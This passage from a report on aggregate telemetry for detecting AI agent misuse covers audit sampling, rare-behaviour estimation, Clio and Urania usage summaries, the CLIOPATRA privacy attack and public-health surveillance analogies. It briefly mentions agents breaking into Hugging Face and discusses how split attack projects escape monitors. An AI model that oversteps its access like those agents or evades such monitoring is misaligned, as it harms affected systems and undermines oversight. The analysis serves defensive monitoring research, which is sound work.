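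Dobi and colleagues also show how to correct for a labeller that makes mistakes. If f is the false-positive rate, the true rate is (measured rate − f) / (r − f). In the ordinary week, the classifier flags 0.1855% of sessions, and the formula correctly gives 0.09%. But the auditor has to estimate f by checking real sessions. A random sample of 20,000 would contain only about 20 false flags, and the uncertainty in that count means the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.14%. When the measured rate jumps at Pinterest, the team relabels the same sample and sends the most influential cases to experts before it accepts that the rise is real.

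Reading risky sessions more often makes the audit less random and reduces the privacy of innocent customers. About 2,000 harmless sessions a week are certain to be read, often from the same people, such as security researchers whose work resembles an attack.

### Two stages and follow-up

In two-stage sampling, the auditor first picks accounts and then a few sessions from each. Suppose 40,000 accounts run 50 sessions each, and the auditor can read 20,000 sessions. The table shows the chance of reading at least one dangerous session if a single account is dangerous.

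| What the auditor reads | All 50 of the account's sessions are dangerous | 5 of the 50 are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 400 accounts in full | 1% | 1% |
| 4,000 accounts, 5 sessions each | 10% | 4.2% |
| 20,000 accounts, 1 session each | 50% | 5% |
| 20,000 sessions from the whole pool | 40% | 4.9% |

Reading one session from each of many accounts is the best way to find a concentrated attacker, but it gives the least context for recognising a split project. A compromise is to read one session per account, and read the account's other sessions only if something seems odd. This makes the audit less anonymous, because the provider must be able to find them. *Magnet* (2026), for example, proposes a detector that gathers evidence from many sessions under a user ID.

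Following up every odd session would expose many innocent customers. Suppose reviewers sample 1% of sessions and, in that sample, flag 5% of the split project's pieces and 0.5% of harmless sessions as odd. In a given week, they would have a 10% chance of opening one of the project's 40 accounts, but they would also open about 100 innocent accounts and read another 5,000 sessions. Even if they found one of the project's accounts, they would need something that links it to the other 39, some of which are with other providers.

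### Estimating rare behaviour from near misses

An auditor can also estimate the rate of a behavior that hasn't happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query is to make a model misbehave, even if it didn't when tested. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −6.9, so testing ten times as many queries multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. If this pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a 0.6% chance, the riskiest in 100,000 has a 2% chance, and the riskiest in a million has a 5% chance. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of curve to the ten highest values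 in their test set.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their main method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But the forecasts rely on only ten values, so they depend on which queries happened to be in the test set. Jones and colleagues also didn't test what happens when users' requests change or when attackers adapt to the model.

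Measuring a tiny probability can require asking a model the same question thousands of times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer answers. It alters the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collects answers from the altered model, and weights each one by how much more or less likely the original model would have been to give it. With 500 answers, the method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

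They also show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but 74% when asked 10,000 times. Rewording a request, even innocently, could change the probability of an answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly found that estimates for rare, severe behaviour varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts.

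This approach measures how a model behaves, so it can't estimate how many operators are planning an attack. It is better suited to dangers that come from the model itself, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. With agents, the auditor has to simulate the files and websites that the agent uses, because letting an untested agent repeat its actions on real systems could do harm. Williams and colleagues did this for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using a language model to simulate the tools. Another model did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones. The auditor has to assume that the pattern continues beyond the sample. The provider also has to keep the sampled customers' prompts and run them again, perhaps hundreds of times.

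### What sampling does for privacy

In a random audit, an auditor reads a few people's sessions in full and leaves the rest unread. This is less fair than it seems, because regular users will probably have a session read eventually. With a 1% sample, someone who runs one agent session a week has a 41% chance of having a session read within a year. Someone who runs 20 a week will almost certainly have at least one read, and can expect about ten.

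For anyone who sees only the published results, however, sampling strengthens differential privacy. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, analyse this effect. An operator who isn't in the sample can't affect the result, and an outsider doesn't know who is in it. *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the formula for a release that satisfies differential privacy with ε on a sample of share s:

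ε′ = ln(1 + s × (e^ε − 1)).

With a 1% sample, ε = 1 becomes 0.017 and ε = 5 becomes 0.91. Any δ also shrinks a hundredfold. A provider that wants ε′ = 1 can therefore add noise of scale 0.19, instead of 1, to the sampled count.

This is a side benefit of auditing, not a reason to sample. When the provider multiplies the sampled count by 100 to estimate the total for the week, the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 27, but the sampling error is about 420. A full count at the same ε needs noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4. If a classifier can label every session accurately enough, a full count is much more precise for the same privacy.

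The stronger guarantee holds only while the sample stays secret, since only the original ε guarantee protects a session from anyone who knows it was sampled. The stronger guarantee also applies only to the unit that the provider samples. An operator with 1,000 sessions is almost certain to be in a sample of sessions, so the operator's total activity gets practically no extra protection. Risk-weighted sampling gives no extra protection to people whose sessions the auditor always reads.

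It also matters that the audit selects sessions separately. Steinke's *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) describes a scheme that includes everyone with probability p and otherwise includes nobody. Each person has the same chance of inclusion as in an ordinary sample, but the scheme adds no meaningful privacy. A provider that audited every session in one randomly chosen week out of 100 would have this problem, because the published result would show which week it was.

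### Why tax audits deter

Tax authorities also audit a small share of returns, but they know who filed each one. Suppose an operator expects to gain $10,000 from an attack and has a 1% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $1 million to make the attack unprofitable on average. If the auditor can't connect a session to an operator, no one can fine the operator, however many sessions the auditor reads.

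Tax audit rates in the United States are about as low as the 1% in these examples. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the share of returns audited fell from 0.92% in 2010 to 0.56% for 2014 returns. In the study it describes, people who had been randomly audited paid more tax than similar people who hadn't, with a clear difference from the second year. Axios' *IRS deterrence effect is under fire* (2025) reports an estimate that deterrence brings in at least three times as much money as the audit itself.

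*Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* found that Norwegians caught in random audits complied better for six years although they paid no penalty, partly because they may have learned the rules. *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions* (Christiansen, 2024) studied more than 17,000 randomly audited returns from self-employed people and found that those who had made honest mistakes complied better afterwards, but deliberate evaders didn't change. If AI operators behave the same way, audits will mostly improve compliance among careless companies, not attackers.

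Audits can even reduce compliance. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* found that people in Britain became less compliant after a random audit showed they were compliant. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits* found no improvement among taxpayers whose audits turned up no additional income. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that audits by post sometimes reduce compliance, while face-to-face audits generally increase it. An operator who learns that an auditor has read its sessions and found nothing might conclude that the auditor misses a lot.

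All these effects require the person to know about the audit. Pinterest's system is designed not to have them, because Dobi and colleagues use its labels only for measurement and never to act against a user. This makes the measurement less intrusive and gives users one less reason to avoid being sampled.

Audits could deter providers from misreporting without identifying their customers. A financial auditor similarly checks a sample of a company's transactions and holds the company responsible for its accounts. Suppose provider C reports 310 probing sessions when it had 1,310. An inspector who reads a random 1% of C's sessions will find about 13 probing sessions, instead of the three expected if the report were true. If the inspector challenges the report on finding nine or more, C will be caught about 90% of the time, while a provider that truthfully reported 310 would be challenged only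 about 0.5% of the time. C can remove its customers' names before the inspector reads anything, because C, not its customers, will pay the fine.

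## Usage summaries published by AI providers

AI companies already publish anonymous figures about how people use their models, mostly as research on work, education or health. The best documented come from Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026. Clio sorts conversations into groups and describes each group in words, so it could reveal a kind of misuse that a count of predefined categories would miss.

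### How Clio works

The process that Tamkin and colleagues describe comes down to five steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details. An ordinary program records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard method called k-means then groups conversations whose numbers are close together, which can produce thousands of clusters.
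3. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A last model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the ones that fail.

Analysts see each cluster's title, description and size, with the clusters arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. They can also colour a map of the clusters by growth rate, which is close to what an early-warning system would display.

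To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 84% in a second set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs. They attribute part of the drop to the model that wrote the second set, which tended to avoid such subjects. Still, a warning system would mostly process conversations like those in the second set.

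In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% contained details that could identify a person or a small group. After the first step this fell to 1.5%, and none of the final cluster descriptions contained any such details. A language model did the scoring, though it had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

### The version for safety work

Anthropic's public promises about Clio cover its use for research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees get no access to raw conversations and that Clio never analyses the behaviour of a particular person or customer. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the company otherwise couldn't identify and act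 against accounts that break its rules.

In one safety run, Clio found a large cluster of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic's investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinating to produce spam, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. Clio also exposed people reselling access to the model. When monitoring before the 2024 US election turned up a suspicious cluster, staff often ran Clio again on that part of the data, and they read a limited number of conversations.

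Anthropic's choice is evidence that stopping misuse requires more than anonymous summaries. It is weaker evidence about early warning, which doesn't involve banning anyone. The spam cluster was large and covered many accounts, so it would probably have met the size limits and appeared in an anonymous release. But many people ask for search-engine keywords for ordinary reasons, and only an investigation of the accounts showed that these requests were coordinated. The resellers used only "several accounts", so a rule requiring a minimum number of accounts might have hidden them completely.

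Minimum cluster sizes would hide most of the five cases if a provider ran Clio on 250,000 of the two million sessions in the ordinary week and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 sessions or 20 accounts. This assumes that each case ends up in its own cluster, which is optimistic.

| Case | Expected sessions in the sample | Expected accounts in the sample | Research settings | Safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
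| Surge across 600 operators | 225 | 198 | Visible | Visible |
| One operator with 1,000 agents | 125 | 1 | Dropped | Visible, with the account |
| Single grave act | 0.125 | 0.125 | Dropped | Visible only if sampled |
| Project split over 40 accounts | 25 | 19 | Dropped | Visible |
| Agent on its owner's machine | 0 | 0 | Absent | Absent |

The spam accounts were detected because they all did the same thing. A real split project would probably not form a cluster, because the pieces of a well-divided project differ from each other and resemble ordinary work.

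A single seriously harmful act would probably be lost in a larger cluster even if the provider sampled it. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is "not useful" for rare but very consequential behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse. They add that it can't prove that a type of behaviour is absent, because any step in its process may go wrong and users may try to evade it. An official who saw no alarming cluster would therefore learn little about the most serious dangers.

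### Extracting a person's illness from the summaries

Clio's privacy protections are rules and instructions to models, without a mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say that differential privacy is hard to apply to free text. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether the protections would hold against an outsider who adds their own conversations to those Clio analyses. They used a local copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. They placed an artificial conversation, in which a user discussed an illness, among 1,000 real ones from a public collection, and repeated this for 100 such users. The attacker knew the user's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease from the published summaries, but could decline to guess if the summaries didn't reveal it.

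| Models running the copy of Clio | Users for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

A strong language model that saw only the age, sex and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22% of users, but it couldn't identify which of its guesses were right. The attacker could be certain which of its own guesses were right, which makes even the 17% serious.

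The headline figure of 65% overstates the danger to Anthropic's users because it comes from Qwen, a family of open-weight models for which nobody had adapted Clio's instructions. The attack also weakens as the number of conversations grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one, the share of users exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% (two of the 100 users) among 100,000. Anthropic's own runs often cover more than 100,000 conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a privacy system has to protect everyone.

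Clio's worst result came from its final check. In one series of tests across the four model families, the attacker extracted the disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and the checking model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score of 5, with the explanation that they contained no names or places and that age, sex and symptoms were general information. Tamkin and colleagues had measured the checker's 98% accuracy mostly on a different problem, detecting private details that people and models had inserted into harmless descriptions. The final check therefore missed the same kind of private information as the earlier steps. In another test with Claude models, the attacker recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 artificial conversations about programming, so the weakness isn't specific to medicine.

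Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. The company acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

### The August 2026 pilot and its audit

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reports the results of a pilot that gave outsiders more access to the summaries. It describes three studies, by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, each on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote their own questions but received only clusters and tallies, and Anthropic staff read every cluster description before passing it on. The company has also made the data public.

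Before publishing the data, Anthropic had a laboratory at Imperial College London try to break its privacy. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the testers had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, and a document that set out which harms counted. They couldn't identify any user, but they connected one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

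The audit tested only the published data, not whether an outsider could plant conversations beforehand, as in CLIOPATRA. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, so attackers wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking. Their conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a cluster that meets the minimums, and get past automated and human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that automated accounts already send huge numbers of conversations to AI services.

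Anthropic's argument that sampling protects users is strong because an attacker can't influence whether the target's conversation is in the sample. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attack on someone who had a single relevant conversation will fail 999 times in 1,000, even if the attacker does everything else perfectly. Someone who discusses an illness with Claude every day is much more exposed.

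The argument about secret dates would not apply to regular telemetry, because everyone would know that a weekly release covers the past week, and an attacker who failed one week could try again the next. Anthropic also argues that nobody can learn much by combining its studies, since each has its own sample and period. It says it would reconsider if it ever followed usage over time, as early warning does. A provider publishing weekly text summaries would therefore need a new threat model, and probably much larger samples and minimums.

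Providers can avoid much of the risk of exposing private details by publishing only counts in fixed categories, since these contain no text from conversations. If the counts are exact, someone could still subtract one from another to learn about an individual user.

### Why cluster sizes are poor measurements

Anthropic warns its partners not to use Clio's clusters to judge how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can appear to grow from one week to the next only because Clio divided the conversations differently. About 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several subjects, but Clio assigns each conversation to a single cluster.

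The descriptions also tend to exaggerate. The instructions encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and it tends to name even minor problems, so ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice". The model will also find something wrong in every conversation if the question requires it to. Anthropic removed one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. Nobody outside the company can check that suspicion against the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users.

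Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains. For early warning, a provider following this advice would publish weekly counts for a fixed list of categories and occasionally use clusters to decide what to add to the list. Its own staff could review the clusters, so the cluster descriptions need not leave the company.

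Anthropic also withheld information that would be useful in a warning system. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each study. It shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had bypassed its safeguards. This is sensible for a public release, since such descriptions would teach others the method. But other providers and security agencies would need to know about new methods, and would have to receive them through a confidential channel.

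### Urania: summaries with a guarantee

Liu and colleagues built a similar system at Google, called Urania, that does satisfy differential privacy. It adds noise when choosing cluster centres and measuring cluster sizes. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the count of each keyword. The model that writes a cluster's description receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations.

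Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared its summaries with those of a simplified Clio that adds no noise. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the noise-free summaries that also appear in Urania's. A judge model read a conversation with both summaries and chose the better summary. In the table, the total ε is the sum of the amounts allocated to clusters, sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

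| Setting | Total ε | Topic coverage | Judge prefers the private summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

With other keyword lists, the judge preferred the private summaries up to 70% of the time. But the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to about 300 at the strongest. Without noise, Urania's method had a coverage of 0.907, so the noise caused most of the loss of coverage. Even the "high privacy" setting has an ε of 5, which is a weak guarantee, and coverage would presumably be even lower at ε = 1.

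The judge can prefer summaries that leave out over 90% of topics because it compares them on a random sample of conversations, and most conversations are about common subjects. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 conversations fall into three large topics and the other 100 into 50 topics with two conversations each. If the noise hides the small topics, the summaries cover only 3 of the 53 topics, or 6%, but still describe 90% of the conversations. Restricting the summaries to frequent keywords may even improve them by making them shorter and more focused. Both kinds of summary still scored poorly, averaging less than 1.4 when a model rated them from 1 to 5.

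A system that describes 90% of conversations well may be good enough for product research, but coverage matters far more than the judge's preference in early warning, because a new danger usually begins as one of the topics with two conversations. Noise causes only part of the loss. As privacy tightens, the clustering method also finds fewer usable centres and puts some of them far from any conversation. Between the two weakest privacy settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11% but coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a better clustering method might lose less, though some loss seems unavoidable.

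Urania resisted the CLIOPATRA attack better than Clio did. Annamalai and colleagues found that at ε = 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both values of ε give extremely weak formal guarantees, so the noise helped more than those guarantees require. Peter Kairouz of Google Research is an author of both the Urania and CLIOPATRA papers, and the comparison includes no results from an independent group.

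Urania isn't yet suited to regular reporting. Liu and colleagues leave open how to protect all of a user's conversations together and how to run the system on a continuing stream of conversations. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that Urania also forms new clusters for each data set, so this week's clusters may not match last week's. Razeghi's alternative fixes the list of concepts in advance, caps what each user can add, and publishes the largest totals, with noise added. A language model writes its summary from those totals alone, and a program checks every figure and comparison in the text against them. Weeks can then be compared, but the summary can't include a concept that isn't on the list. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and on reviews of beauty products and restaurants, not on conversations with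 AI systems.

### What other companies publish, and who receives it

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have similar systems, according to Annamalai and colleagues. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT uses a language model to remove personal details, then classifiers to apply labels from fixed lists of up to 333. The company publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Microsoft's study of health questions to its assistant Copilot summarises and groups conversations much as Clio does. Google's system, ATLAS, removes personal details and then sorts conversations into categories. Annamalai and colleagues think all three are vulnerable in principle to planted conversations, but they haven't tried to attack them. OpenAI's fixed labels leave no free text that could reveal a secret, though an attacker could still use fake users to reach the 100-user minimum.

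All of these systems were designed to show what people commonly do. A study of health questions or office work can leave out rare topics and appear a few months late without harm. Anthropic's pilot published summaries of conversations about three months after they took place, even though the company had to arrange only three studies.

Providers also supply summaries to their business customers. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* describes Smart Reports, a tool that shows a company what kinds of work a team does with Claude over up to 28 days. The reports hide employees' names by default, but the company can enable a setting that lets the reader reveal them, and a log records each time this happens. Conversations about health, politics, religion or union activity count only towards the totals, and the company can't change that. The anonymity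 of Smart Reports therefore depends partly on the customer's settings, while Clio's depends on whether Anthropic is using it for research or to look for misuse.

The three groups that received data in Anthropic's pilot didn't include a government, though officials can download the published summaries. These cover people on individual plans, but not business customers or developers who connect their own software to Claude. They also leave out companies' internal tests of models, where the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running. Anthropic has chosen a different approach to that kind of danger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees office space and access to internal tools much like that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without prior approval,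 apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data.

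## Disease surveillance as a model

Public health agencies already give regular early warnings, mostly using data that contain no names. They count symptoms and test sewage, and identify who is ill only when something looks wrong. Researchers have measured how well these methods work, so designers of aggregate telemetry have some practical evidence to learn from.

### Counting symptoms before diagnoses

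A doctor may wait days for a laboratory to say what made a patient ill. Syndromic surveillance doesn't wait for the diagnosis and counts symptoms instead, such as coughs or diarrhoea. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, describe how this works in Seattle:

1. Each morning, emergency departments send the health department a record of every visit from the day before, including the patient's age, sex, home zip code and complaint.
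2. A program looks for key words in the complaint and assigns the visit to a syndrome, such as respiratory illness.
3. Another program compares each syndrome's daily count with the number it expects from past data.
4. If the count is unusually high, the program raises an alert and staff decide whether to investigate.

The program that searches for keywords acts as a classifier. None of this requires names, but age, sex and zip code can be enough to single out a person in a small town. The privacy protection is therefore weaker than with secure aggregation.

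To track disease, England combines counts from a telephone helpline, family doctors during and outside office hours, and emergency departments. These counts include very few of the people who are ill. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) estimates that in a flu pandemic 10% of ill people see a family doctor in office hours, the system covers 64% of these visits, and doctors record only 6% of the patients as having a flu-like illness. The count from office-hours visits therefore includes about one ill person in 260. It can still show a pandemic as long as that share stays the same.

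### How large an outbreak has to be

Colón-González and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to the usual counts from England's surveillance systems and recorded when the alarm went off three days in a row. The table gives the results for the most sensitive sources.

| Simulated outbreak | Day of the alarm | People ill by then |
|---|---|---|
| Flu pandemic, each case infects 1.57 others | 102 | 9,400 |
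| Flu pandemic, each case infects 2.25 others | 61 | 12,600 |
| Flu pandemic, each case infects 2.93 others | 47 | 14,200 |
| Contaminated tap water, smallest outbreak with an even chance of detection | 18–21 | 700–1,300 |

England has about 56 million people, so the flu alarm goes off when roughly 17 to 25 people in 100,000 are ill. The warning is useful because almost everyone is still uninfected at that point. The water alarm is much less useful because the contamination in this scenario lasts only three days, and Colón-González and colleagues doubt that an alarm about three weeks later would help anyone. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*, a 2021 review, includes a simulation in which outbreaks of fewer than 1,000 cases would probably go unnoticed. It also lists a system that found outbreaks of under 100 cases but needed a lot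 of staff and local knowledge.

Only about 0.8% of the alarms raised by unusual counts in England lead to any public health action. This low rate is acceptable because staff first compare the alarm with other evidence, such as laboratory results, without contacting any patients.

The time an agency gains from surveillance depends largely on how many false alarms it accepts. Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, simulated the release of anthrax spores around Norfolk, Virginia. In the simulations, doctors identified the first case after about four days. A symptom count that gave a false alarm every ten days detected the outbreak before doctors did in 51% to 59% of simulations, and the average gain was about a day. With a false alarm only every 40 days, it did so in 19% to 28%, and the average gain fell to eight hours. Detecting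 an anthrax outbreak a day earlier can save thousands of lives, but some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could use up the whole gain.

In Seattle, Jackson and colleagues tested six methods on simulated outbreaks of 5 to 50 cases, allowing one alert per 100 days. The best method detected 54% of the outbreaks. It detected 85% when the syndrome normally had two visits a day but only 28% when it had 60, so small outbreaks were far easier to detect in narrow categories. All six methods worked best on large, sudden jumps, which a doctor or anyone looking at the chart would probably notice anyway. They often missed slow rises, for which a statistical alarm would be most useful.

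### Testing sewage

People infected with some viruses shed them into the sewers, whether or not they feel ill. In wastewater surveillance, a machine at a treatment plant typically collects small amounts of sewage over a day and mixes them into one sample. A laboratory extracts the genetic material and measures how much of it comes from a particular virus. Analysts correct for dilution, such as from rain, and compare the result with earlier samples. If the virus appears where it was absent, or its concentration keeps rising, they raise an alarm.

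Wastewater tests can detect a disease even when very few people in a large population are infected. *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids* reports that the detection limit at eight California treatment works averaged 1.4 new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 residents. In the smallest area, that was a single case. *Direct wastewater extraction as a simple and effective method for SARS-CoV-2 surveillance* puts the limit at about five per 100,000. *Early-pandemic wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 in Southern Nevada* reports that tests there in 2020 began to detect the virus steadily once total confirmed cases had passed ten per 100,000.

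These detection limits make the method look more sensitive than it is, because they are based on confirmed cases and many infected people never took a test. *Evaluating the theoretical performance of aircraft wastewater monitoring* raises this objection to an estimated limit of 3.8 cases per 100,000. It is also uncertain how much earlier sewage shows an outbreak than case reports do. *Direct wastewater extraction* found that sewage measurements best matched the cases reported three days later, but could not establish a definite lead.

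Wastewater testing becomes less reliable as the area it covers gets smaller. *Building-Level Detection Threshold of SARS-CoV-2 in Wastewater* describes a campus where buildings usually had one case at a time. Testing detected about 40% of the cases, and about 60% of its predictions were right. Another campus detected about 10% when a residence hall had one or two cases. Testing a single building is also much less anonymous. Fortune (2022) describes Wisconsin scientists searching for the source of one unusual strain, and warns that such a search can end at somebody's home. David Larsen, a wastewater epidemiologist, told the magazine that testing a whole city isn't unethical on its face, but that tracing a variant to a specific place makes him nervous.

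A standard laboratory test finds only the virus it was designed for. Reading all the genetic material in a sample can reveal something unexpected, but usually only once many more people are infected than a standard test requires.

### Polio in New York and London

Polio suits wastewater testing well because fewer than one infected person in 100 becomes paralysed. A country that looks only for paralysed patients misses silent spread, a limitation that *Sporadic detection of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 using next-generation sequencing* notes in Canada's system. The weakened live virus in some oral vaccines can occasionally mutate into a form that spreads and paralyses people, as happened in 2022.

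Laboratories repeatedly found poliovirus in London sewage from February to July, according to *Lessons from Vaccine-Related Poliovirus in Israel, UK and USA*. These findings alerted health officials without a case of paralysis. Officials then looked for the virus among residents between October 2022 and April 2023, as *Community surveillance after detection of poliovirus in the environment in London* describes.

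Laboratories began testing New York's sewage for polio after an unvaccinated young adult in Rockland County became paralysed in the summer of 2022. Ryerson, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2*, report that the sewage contained virus genetically linked to the patient's. *Wastewater Surveillance for Poliovirus in Selected Jurisdictions, United States, 2022–2023* found that polio had entered New York twice, and that one of these introductions led to lasting spread in several counties and to the paralytic case. Tests in five other states and cities found no polio, and the study calls the value of routine testing outside an outbreak "unclear".

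*Detection of Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Type 2 in Wastewater* (Huseynov, Saxentoff and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent findings similar to London's. Between September and December 2024, laboratories found related polioviruses in the sewage of 16 cities in five European countries, and nobody reported a human case. It is hard to know how much harm the warnings prevented, because high vaccination rates may have protected people anyway.

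### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google began to estimate flu activity from people's searches. This was faster than the reports of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and needed no patient records. But in February 2013, Google's estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's figure, which Google had built the system to predict. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks up to September 2013, according to SiliconANGLE (2014). The system also missed the 2009 flu pandemic, according to BigDATAwire (2014).

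Lazer et al. (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that even three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu activity better than Google Flu Trends did. They thought the system was still useful, because combining its estimates with the delayed CDC data and recalibrating it regularly gave better results than either source alone.

Google Flu Trends drifted from actual flu rates even though nobody was trying to manipulate it. People also search for flu when it is in the news, and changes to the search engine may have altered what they typed. Counts of AI agents can drift in the same way, and the same remedy applies. A provider could publish a fast count every day and correct it every few weeks against a careful random audit.

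### From sewage to a named patient

Public health agencies usually monitor disease in tiers, each examining fewer people in more detail than the last. The table shows how this works for polio and what the equivalent might be for AI agents.

| Tier | Polio | AI agents | Who is identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population signal | Virus in a city's sewage | Rise in the weekly count of probing sessions | Nobody |
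| Sentinel sites | A few places that staff test more often | A few companies that let auditors follow their agents closely | The site |
| Laboratory confirmation | Genetic comparison with known polioviruses | Comparison of flagged sessions with the logs of the systems they probed | Nobody, or a patient or account by code |
| Case investigation | Interviews with patients and their contacts | Examination of particular accounts | Named people |

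Poland went through the first tiers in late 2024. Wieczorek, Gad and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 from sewage samples*, report finding the virus in two samples, the first of which matched viruses found in Spain, Germany, Finland and Britain. Officials then took samples more often and stepped up the search for patients with sudden paralysis, without needing to know who had shed the virus.

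Patients lose their anonymity at the last tier, under conditions set by law. In England, regulations from 2010 require doctors who suspect certain diseases, including polio, to report the patient's name and address to the local authority. American states have similar rules, and the federal privacy rule for medical records lets doctors comply without the patient's consent. Local or state health departments normally keep the names and report cases to the national agency without them. Investigators don't tell a patient's contacts who named them. A comparable rule for agents would list in advance the kinds of activity that allow a provider to pass on an operator's name.

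A doctor knows the patient's name, just as an AI provider knows the account. Central public health agencies can work without names because doctors have them. In New York, for example, one identified patient led to the sewage testing.

Individual records also make it possible to detect much smaller clusters than totals do. *A case-association cluster detection and visualisation tool* describes a method that compares cases of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, and groups similar ones. In a simulation, the method detected 95% of outbreaks with five or more cases, and 7.4% of its alarms were false. An outbreak of five would not be noticeable in a national count of coughs. The records can omit names as long as they include enough detail to link each case to others.

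### Researchers who have made the comparison

Several researchers have applied epidemiology to AI, mostly to incident reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, write that AI systems, like pathogens, "interact with populations of unknown size". They therefore estimate harm and exposure separately, so that they don't mistake an increase in use for an increase in danger.

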